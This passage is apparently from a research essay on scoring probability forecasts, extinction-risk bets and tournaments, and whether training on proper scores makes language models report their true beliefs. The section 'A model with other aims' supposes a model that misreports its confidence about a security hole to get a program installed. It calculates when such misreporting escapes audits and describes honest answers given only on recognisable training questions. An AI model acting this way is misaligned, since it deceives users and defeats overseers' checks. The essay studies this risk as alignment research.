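Leaving patients out raises the figure because the study records early deaths among the late joiners but never records that any of them survived the year. The weighted Brier score corrects this by dividing each observed patient's score by the chance of observing that outcome. An early death counts once, while a later death or a full year's survival counts twice, because the study followed only half the patients that long. For the adapted log score, the forecaster gives a probability of death in each period. If a patient dies, the score is the logarithm of the probability for that period, and if the record ends at six months, it is the logarithm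 of the probability of surviving six months.

The log version uses the partial records directly and needs no estimate of how many patients the study follows, but its losses are unlimited, as with any log score. The Brier version limits the loss unless the weights become very large, but it uses partial records only to estimate those weights. Both methods require the end of a record to be unrelated to the patient's later risk, given what the forecaster knows. If patients leave the study because they are getting worse, both give the wrong answer. The record would look the same whether all of those patients died within the year or none did, so no score computed from it could differ between the two cases.

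### Why no data set can teach the probability of extinction

Extinction ends every record at the moment of the event. The weighted Brier score would require dividing by zero. The adapted log score would cover only people who were still alive when last observed, so the highest-scoring report would be a 100% chance of survival.

No other formula can do better if all payments come from survivors. Let *T*(*q*) be any payment for a report *q* in a surviving world. A forecaster with credence *p* in the event expects (1 − *p*)*T*(*q*). The factor 1 − *p* is the same for every report, so the credence can't affect which report is best.

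Training has the same limit, because no data set can contain the outcome "nobody was left to record it". If developers include past questions about human extinction, the answer is always "no", and training pushes the model's reported probability of extinction towards zero. If they leave those questions out, training doesn't reward that report directly, so it depends only on how the model generalises from other events.

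Training on questions that resolve could sensibly generalise to forecasts of extinction, since a model that has learned how often wars escalate and how pandemics spread has relevant evidence. But models trained on news questions also learn that most of the events people ask about do not happen, and this could lower their forecasts of extinction whether or not the risk is low. Two models could earn identical scores on every question that resolves and still report extinction risks of 0.1% and 10%.

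### Paying the forecaster before the event

The argument against *T*(*q*) assumes that all the money comes afterwards. If the forecaster values money now, a developer can pay *S*(*q*, 1) at once, as though the event were certain, and collect the difference later if the world survives. With the ticket payoff 2*qx* − *q*², the forecaster receives 2*q* − *q*² immediately and repays 2*q* if the world survives. A forecaster whose credence is 20% and who reports it honestly receives 0.36 now and expects to repay 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, for an expected gain of 0.04. Reporting zero would gain nothing, and reporting 50% would lose 0.05 on average.

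The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100 up front. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

Without interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of doom is above 50%, and Caplan gains if it is below. With a real interest rate *r*, the break-even probability over 13 years is

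$$p=1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2},$$

which is 35% at 2% interest and almost zero at 5.5%. Caplan accordingly described the bet as mainly one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%. In a comment, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily express a firm view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to put Caplan's luck on the side of survival.

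Later bets offered worse terms to the pessimist. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colbourn $250, for which Colbourn owes an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years requires a real return of at least 19% a year. Vasco Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* (2024) describes a larger bet that Colbourn had already accepted. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

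Colbourn put the chance of not having to repay at about 50%, while Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. We can't infer either number from the stakes, but at most that the two men were on opposite sides of a threshold. Even that is doubtful, because Colbourn said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger, and he also expected the money to do more good in 2024 than twice as much would in 2028.

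Repayment is the practical obstacle. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum to beat an ordinary investment, and he expected to receive 90%. Others wanted security, but Colbourn had heard that a contract against his house would probably be unenforceable. Locking money away as collateral also defeats the purpose of paying the pessimist first, because the pessimist can't use it before the end.

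Such bets work poorly for small risks. At a 1% chance of doom, the fair repayment on $100 after 13 years is $101.01 plus interest. The extra dollar adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the annual interest rate, and a slight doubt about repayment would outweigh it.

Advance payment also has no counterpart in ordinary training. Developers could update a model now as though extinction had happened and correct the update later, but if they survive to make the correction, the two steps together are roughly equivalent to training on the answer "no".

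### Warning signs and chains of questions

Developers can instead score forecasts of events that would leave the scorer able to give the reward. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend clusters of early-warning questions. Each question should correlate strongly with the long-run risk but weakly with the others, so that every answer adds information. For a great-power war, the cluster might include smaller military clashes and failed arms talks. Like other short-term indicators, these need a known link to the final event, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate it. The method would also miss a catastrophe that arrives without warning.

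A warning sign is also most useful when people who disagree about the risk make different predictions about the sign. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one of which put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. Coherence limits how much a single question can change an estimate. If the sceptics give a warning sign a 5% chance and would raise their estimate to 1% if it appeared, they must lower it to about 0.07% if it does not. Either way, their estimate stays far below 20%.

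Developers can split the risk of extinction into a chain of conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* divides extinction by AI into three steps: human-level AI arrives by 2100, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. If the probabilities are 80%, 20% and 10%, each conditional on the steps before it, the probability of extinction is 1.6%. Developers can score the first step, and perhaps the second if investigators can establish what an AI wants. They cancel a conditional question if its condition fails, which does no harm as long as the cancellation carries no information about the conditional answer.

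The last step never gets scored if the answer is "yes". A forecaster could lower its probability from 10% to 1%, cutting the total to 0.16%, without lowering their score on the earlier steps. Much of the disagreement also seems to be about this step. In a follow-up survey that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 raised this only to 1%, still below the 3% that experts gave without that assumption.

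### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and included 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the overall results, and the discussion below it adds the figures for nuclear war.

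| Event by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The organisers could not pay for correct predictions of extinction, so they used most of the money to reward arguments that persuaded others, accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. The last method is called reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues had proposed pairing every question that takes years to resolve with one about another team's median forecast, so that organisers can score the second question within days.

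This design avoids paying people to report zero, but they can still predict other people's numbers well without reporting their own honestly. The tournament therefore still relied on honesty for the extinction forecasts. Astral Codex Ten considers that reasonable for people with good records, and adds that the stakes were tiny at such low probabilities. Humanity's survival until 2100 would favour a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3% by odds of only 1.03 to 1, so it would hardly improve anyone's reputation.

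The incentives to persuade did not produce agreement, and few participants changed their minds during months of discussion. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. That may reflect better judgement, but people with typical views may also find it easier to guess what others think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most concerned about AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. Under reciprocal scoring, they lose money for this error even if they are right about AI.

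The sample of experts was also unusual. According to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. The wording of a question can affect estimates far more than either dropout or the makeup of the sample. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. Experts and superforecasters may be less affected by wording, but nobody had tested them in the same way.

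By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts by more.

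Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat simply extrapolating the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The analysis used only 38 questions, many about related technologies, so it could have missed a modest relationship. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a test over eight years.

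## Whether scored reports express beliefs

A good forecasting record can come from calibration, good use of information or honest reporting of beliefs. A model can have any of these without the others, and a score computed from outcomes does not measure honesty.

### Calibration, information and belief

Suppose that 27% of drug trials succeed and a model reports 27% for every one. Like the constant rain forecast, these reports are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish one trial from another. Their Brier score is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197. Suppose also that the evidence divides the trials into two equal groups, a weaker one with a 7% success rate and a stronger one with a 47% rate. The table compares four models that forecast these trials.

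| Model | Credences (weaker, stronger) | Reports (weaker, stronger) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7%, 47% | 27%, 27% | 0 | 0.197 |
| Informed | 7%, 47% | 7%, 47% | 0 | 0.157 |
| Corrected | 15%, 60% | 7%, 47% | 0 | 0.157 |
| Overoptimistic | 15%, 60% | 15%, 60% | 0.105 | 0.169 |

Unlike the ECE, the Brier score penalises the constant model by 0.2² = 0.04 per question for withholding information it has. But it can't distinguish the informed model from the corrected one, which misreports its credence on every question. The overoptimistic model reports its credences honestly and scores worse than the corrected one.

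### What training selects

The argument that scoring elicits beliefs starts from the forecaster's own expectations. The overoptimistic model has credences of 15% and 60%, so it would expect to lose (0.08² + 0.13²)/2 = 0.012 per question if it reported 7% and 47% instead. If it acts on those credences to get a good score, it will report 15% and 60%.

Training, however, depends on the outcomes that actually occur, and the reports of 7% and 47% score 0.012 better on those outcomes. Updates therefore push the overoptimistic model towards those reports. The model can get there by forming better credences, which would turn it into the informed model, or by keeping its credences and learning a different way to translate them into numbers, which would turn it into the corrected model. Both changes earn the same reward. Training selects a mapping from questions to numbers, rather than rewarding an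 agent whose beliefs and goals are already fixed, as the theory of scoring rules assumes.

Two replies are plausible for capable models. First, if a model's credences already match the frequencies, the honest report also scores best, so there is nothing to correct. Second, over thousands of varied questions, one good estimate that serves every purpose may be easier for a network to learn than a separate correction for each kind of question. But both replies are claims about how networks learn, and neither follows from the score being proper.

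Friedl and colleagues prove a version of the first reply. If an agent is capable enough, and its observations are enough to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. They build on Richens and Everitt's theorem that any agent that performs almost optimally under every change in its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. Forecasting questions rarely meet the condition about observations, because the news in November doesn't determine a trial's result in December.

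### The impossibility theorem

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, even about facts its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it informally in 2021. Friedl and colleagues formalized it with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the facts in an environment, the agent's decisions and its rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe. The graph also includes the developers as an evaluator with limited observations, so they can't base a reward directly on a fact hidden from them.

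Honesty again means giving the answer that the agent considers most probable. This is suboptimal when the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn, as in the referee example. The paper's main theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training.

One of its examples is a model that learns to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every training label is right, so the model could earn full reward either by reporting whether a program is correct or by predicting what the engineer would conclude. The two rules give different answers later, on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

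The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The proof uses one reward for true answers and another for answers that match the evaluator, and the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training.

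The theorem establishes a risk but doesn't give its probability. It depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which real training methods may not satisfy. If gradient descent tends to find the honest rule first, perhaps because it is simpler, the theorem doesn't apply. Nor does it apply if developers reward the model partly for what they find in its internal activations, an approach the paper recommends exploring. But gradient descent might equally favour the simulator, since training on text written by people gives a language model plenty of practice in predicting what people would say.

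Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. One is that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. Another is that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the answer affects only the reward, which excludes the self-fulfilling forecasts discussed earlier.

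Friedl and colleagues explain how their problem differs from the one scoring rules solve. An auctioneer can get bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them, but has to give the winner the object. A deployed model gets no such reward, so training has to shape what it aims at without one. Scoring rules also require a full set of probabilities, while the agents in the paper assert a single answer, as language models usually do in conversation.

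### From resolved events to hidden present facts

When rewards depend on how events turn out, a model gains no advantage from simulating a human grader, at least on the questions used in training. The impossibility theorem doesn't contradict this.

The evaluator here is the process that records outcomes, and it can be perfect on every training question and still fail elsewhere. Suppose that when a carmaker shows a certain warning sign, there is a 30% chance that it is hiding a safety defect, and that a third of hidden defects become public within a year. If the question is whether a defect will become public within a year, the right answer is 10%. A model could reach this number by estimating how likely the claim is to be true, or how likely later records are to confirm it. Both methods give the same answers in training.

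Suppose a regulator then asks whether the carmaker is hiding a defect now. The first habit leads to an answer of 30% and the second to 10%. This is the gap the impossibility theorem describes, except that a news archive replaces the engineer. The theorem concerns single answers, but the same reasoning applies to probabilities. Training can make the problem worse if some questions ask about the defect itself and the resolver records "no" whenever nothing has come to light, because 10% then earns the best score.

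Developers could test which habit a model has learned by training it only on future public events and then asking about present facts established independently of the news. For example, a regulator might inspect a random sample of carmakers with the warning sign and keep the results private. The model would receive articles from before the inspections, and the questions wouldn't mention the planned inspections, since a model that expected an inspection could treat it as the relevant record. With 100 inspections, the observed rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, precise enough to tell 30% from 10%.

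The closest evidence is that the effects of forecasting and confidence training partly transfer to factual quizzes. But someone had already published the answers to those quizzes, so the true answers matched the recorded ones. The quizzes therefore can't show what a model would do when no answer has been recorded.

### A model with other aims

A model might also have aims of its own, such as steering a decision or avoiding further training. It could still care about scores if it expected training to change models that score badly. Suppose such a model is 70% confident that a program contains a security hole but would prefer people to install it. Reporting 10% instead of 70% raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.6² = 0.36 if somebody scores the answer. If getting the program installed is worth 0.02 to the model on the same scale, the model does better by misreporting whenever the chance of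 being scored is below 0.02/0.36, or about 5.6%.

Random audits with scaled-up rewards remove this incentive only if the model can't tell which questions will be scored. They can't help with hidden facts that nobody will ever check.

If a model misreports during training and scores lower as a result, training may correct it. When some sampled answers are honest and others are not, the honest ones earn more on average and become more likely. But a model that reports 10% in every sample could keep doing so, because equal rewards provide no training signal. Ordinary variation in sampling makes this habit harder to maintain.

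A model that pursues other aims without losing any score is a harder case. Training questions have a recognisable form, with a closing date, a resolution criterion and a set of dated articles. A model could report honestly whenever it sees that form and pursue its own aims elsewhere. A general lemma from Friedl and colleagues covers this possibility: if two goals lead to the same optimal behaviour in training, a method that doesn't distinguish between capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal later. Such a model would have an excellent forecasting record, and longer training on the same kind of question wouldn't reveal the wrong goal.

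### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Researchers can look for a mismatch between reports and beliefs by checking whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each.

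Yamin and colleagues' main test is whether a model's decisions contain information about the patient that its reports leave out. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each patient in a group and diagnoses some of them as ill. If 45% of those it diagnoses are really ill and only 20% of the others are, its decisions distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability. A second test is whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires knowing how the model weighs different errors. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities.

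All 16 combinations of four models and four tasks failed the first test. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the reports did not remove the failure, which fits the distinction between calibration and information. On the second test, choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly violated that pattern in one.

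Random variation could explain part of this result. If a model's report and its decision are both noisy expressions of the same credence, the decision adds information simply because it is a second measurement of that credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for such noise in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked nine models for 16 different outputs on each case, including a numerical probability, verbal ratings, bets and other decisions. There were 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, transcripts of the deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, accounts for all 16 outputs.

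For the most capable models, this one number predicted outputs that the researchers had held back, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance. Weaker models did worse on both measures.

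The hidden number takes its scale from the stated probability, so predicting a model's decisions well isn't enough to show that the scale is right. Suppose a model always states half its credence but acts on the full credence. Its report would still predict its decisions very well, but its decision threshold would reveal the mismatch. If told to act on any probability above 20%, it would start acting when its report reached 10%. Smolin and Wilder estimated these thresholds for three models, and those of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, were closest to the instructed values. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was described as a bet.

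This is good evidence that strong models' reports and decisions draw on something in common. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because a model that lied about a case and then acted on the lie in every conversation would pass the tests. Yamin and colleagues say that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Neither experiment trained a model on a scoring rule, so neither shows how such training affects the connection between reports and decisions.

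#### What happened after training on a quadratic reward

Sun and colleagues did train models this way. They rewarded Qwen3-8B with 1 minus the squared distance between its report and the true probability, which they could calculate because their test problems came from known statistical models. In one task, the model estimated the chance of severe hail from seven weather conditions. In a separate conversation, it decided whether to issue a warning, given a stated penalty for each kind of error.

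After training, the average loss from acting on the reports, measured as a share of the largest possible loss, fell by 12.5 percentage points. But the loss from the model's own decisions in the separate conversation fell by only 2.4 points, and those decisions matched the stated probabilities 16.4 points less often than before. When the model could see its earlier report while deciding, the loss from its decisions fell by 11.1 points, so the better estimates improved its decisions mainly when it could see them.

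Training on decisions alone produced the reverse. The loss from decisions fell by 18.4 points, while the loss from acting on the stated probabilities fell by only 2.0. The model therefore seems to have learned forecasting and deciding as partly separate skills in the hail task, as one would expect if training can correct an overoptimistic model.

The results on the other two tasks are less clear. After training on reports, agreement with separate decisions rose by 9.5 points on artificial data tables and fell by 3.8 points on clinical notes. The main patterns also appeared in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Both models are small, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that larger ones connect reports and decisions more closely. Training on actual outcomes could also have different effects from training on true probabilities. Still, this experiment bears most directly on whether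 a proper score changes beliefs or only the reported numbers, and in one of the three tasks training mostly changed the numbers.

#### Whose belief a report expresses

A language model can reason differently each time it answers, so its credence may depend on the run. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about each case, then drew repeated probability estimates from each line. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences in the written reasoning. A report that follows written reasoning therefore expresses a credence that is partly specific to that run, and it will not fully match a decision from another conversation even if both are honest.

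A model's rough level of confidence can be set before it writes anything, while its stated confidence still varies around that level from run to run. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a forecasting model with 32 billion parameters answer without reasoning. Across questions, its average stated confidence had a correlation of 0.90 with its average after reasoning. This is compatible with the result from Smolin and Wilder, which concerns repeated answers to one question.

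### Reading probabilities from internal activations

Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is correct. If a probe predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence does, the network contains information that is missing from its reports.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews findings that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence on more than 90% of questions. On the same questions, probes distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence is close to chance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains it tested.

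The evidence from a trained forecaster is different. Sarfati and colleagues, who work at Goodfire and Eternis, studied an 8-billion-parameter Eternis model trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. On 3,020 answers, their probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe's advantage was mainly in calibration, since it was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.756 and 0.758, respectively).

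In two models without this forecasting training, the probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the reports did. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUC was 0.783 for the probes and 0.691 for the reports; for GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 0.768 and 0.669. After the researchers removed attempts in which the model had already written its answer or probability while reasoning, the probes' advantage remained clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. This pattern is consistent with forecasting training making a model's reports reflect more of its information, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that. Comparing one model before and after training would provide much stronger evidence.

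*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) sorts such results into three cases. A model may express the information on the wrong scale, in which case recalibrating its answers is enough. It may compute the information without expressing it, so that the information can be recovered only from the activations. Or the information may be absent and cannot be recovered. By this classification, the Eternis forecaster mostly has a problem of scale, while GLM-4.5-Air also leaves some information unexpressed.

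Even a successful probe may not measure what the model believes. Researchers usually train probes on correct answers, so the probe learns to predict the truth from whatever features help. Suppose a model firmly believes a popular myth. A probe might still assign it a 20% chance of being true, because the activations contain signs that the claim is the kind that appears in lists of myths. The 20% would be a better forecast than the model's own report, but it wouldn't be the model's credence. Yamin and colleagues also object that the correct answers used as labels bring in outside information.

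Probes can still show whether a report and an internal state change together. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompt. In 460 cases this changed the forecast by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning did not change beyond normal variation. In 78.5% of these 107 cases, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast. Whatever the probe reads is thus closer to the source of the forecast than the written reasoning is. This is further evidence of the weak link between reasoning and report that earlier experiments found.

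### When an internal state counts as a belief

Whether these results concern beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. On one view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder's approach fits this view, and by that standard the strongest models have beliefs about the cases in their tests. On another view, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and plays the right role in producing behaviour. Successful predictions of behaviour are then useful but not conclusive evidence that a system has a belief.

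For the second view, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a model's internal state as a belief. The state must track the truth reasonably well (accuracy), the probabilities it encodes must fit together (coherence), the model must represent beliefs in the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model must rely on the state when it acts (use). Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient alone, since many structures in a network could meet either by accident. Coherence and uniformity come in degrees.

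A proper score directly rewards only accuracy. It can also improve coherence, because incoherent reports lose score, but only on questions that resolve. It rewards uniformity only to the extent that a shared representation helps with the training questions. It doesn't reward use, because nobody scores what the model does with its estimate. In the hail experiment, accuracy improved but use did not.

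Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a practical version of the use criterion. They also checked coherence by asking for a patient's risk both directly and as an average over possible values of a missing detail. All the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor. The models whose decisions best fitted their reports were not always the most coherent, so a model can come close to meeting one criterion while failing another.

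*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines how a model's internal activations relate to its use of confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of confidence. Once both measures were known, the correctness of the answer added almost nothing to predictions of when the model would decline to answer. The model's choice therefore followed its confidence even when that confidence was misplaced. A belief should guide choices in this way, so a probe that predicts correctness can be the wrong tool for finding one.

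These criteria suggest a test in which developers train a large model with a proper score on resolved events, then question it about subjects that never appeared in training. If the model's separate decisions change along with its reports, and altering one internal state shifts both, the result would support the claim that training reached the model's beliefs. The support would be stronger if probes found no information in the activations about hidden facts that the reports had left out.

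The opposing view would gain support if reports kept improving while decisions stayed the same, as nearly happened in the hail task. It would gain more if a model asked about a hidden fact reported the probability of public confirmation instead, or if its reports changed once it had reason to think nobody would score them. Researchers could study this last case with a model trained to know and conceal a particular fact, a kind of experiment Friedl and colleagues recommend. They could then train the model on resolved forecasts, ask about the fact both as a scored question and in ordinary conversation, and compare the answers with what they know the model has learned.
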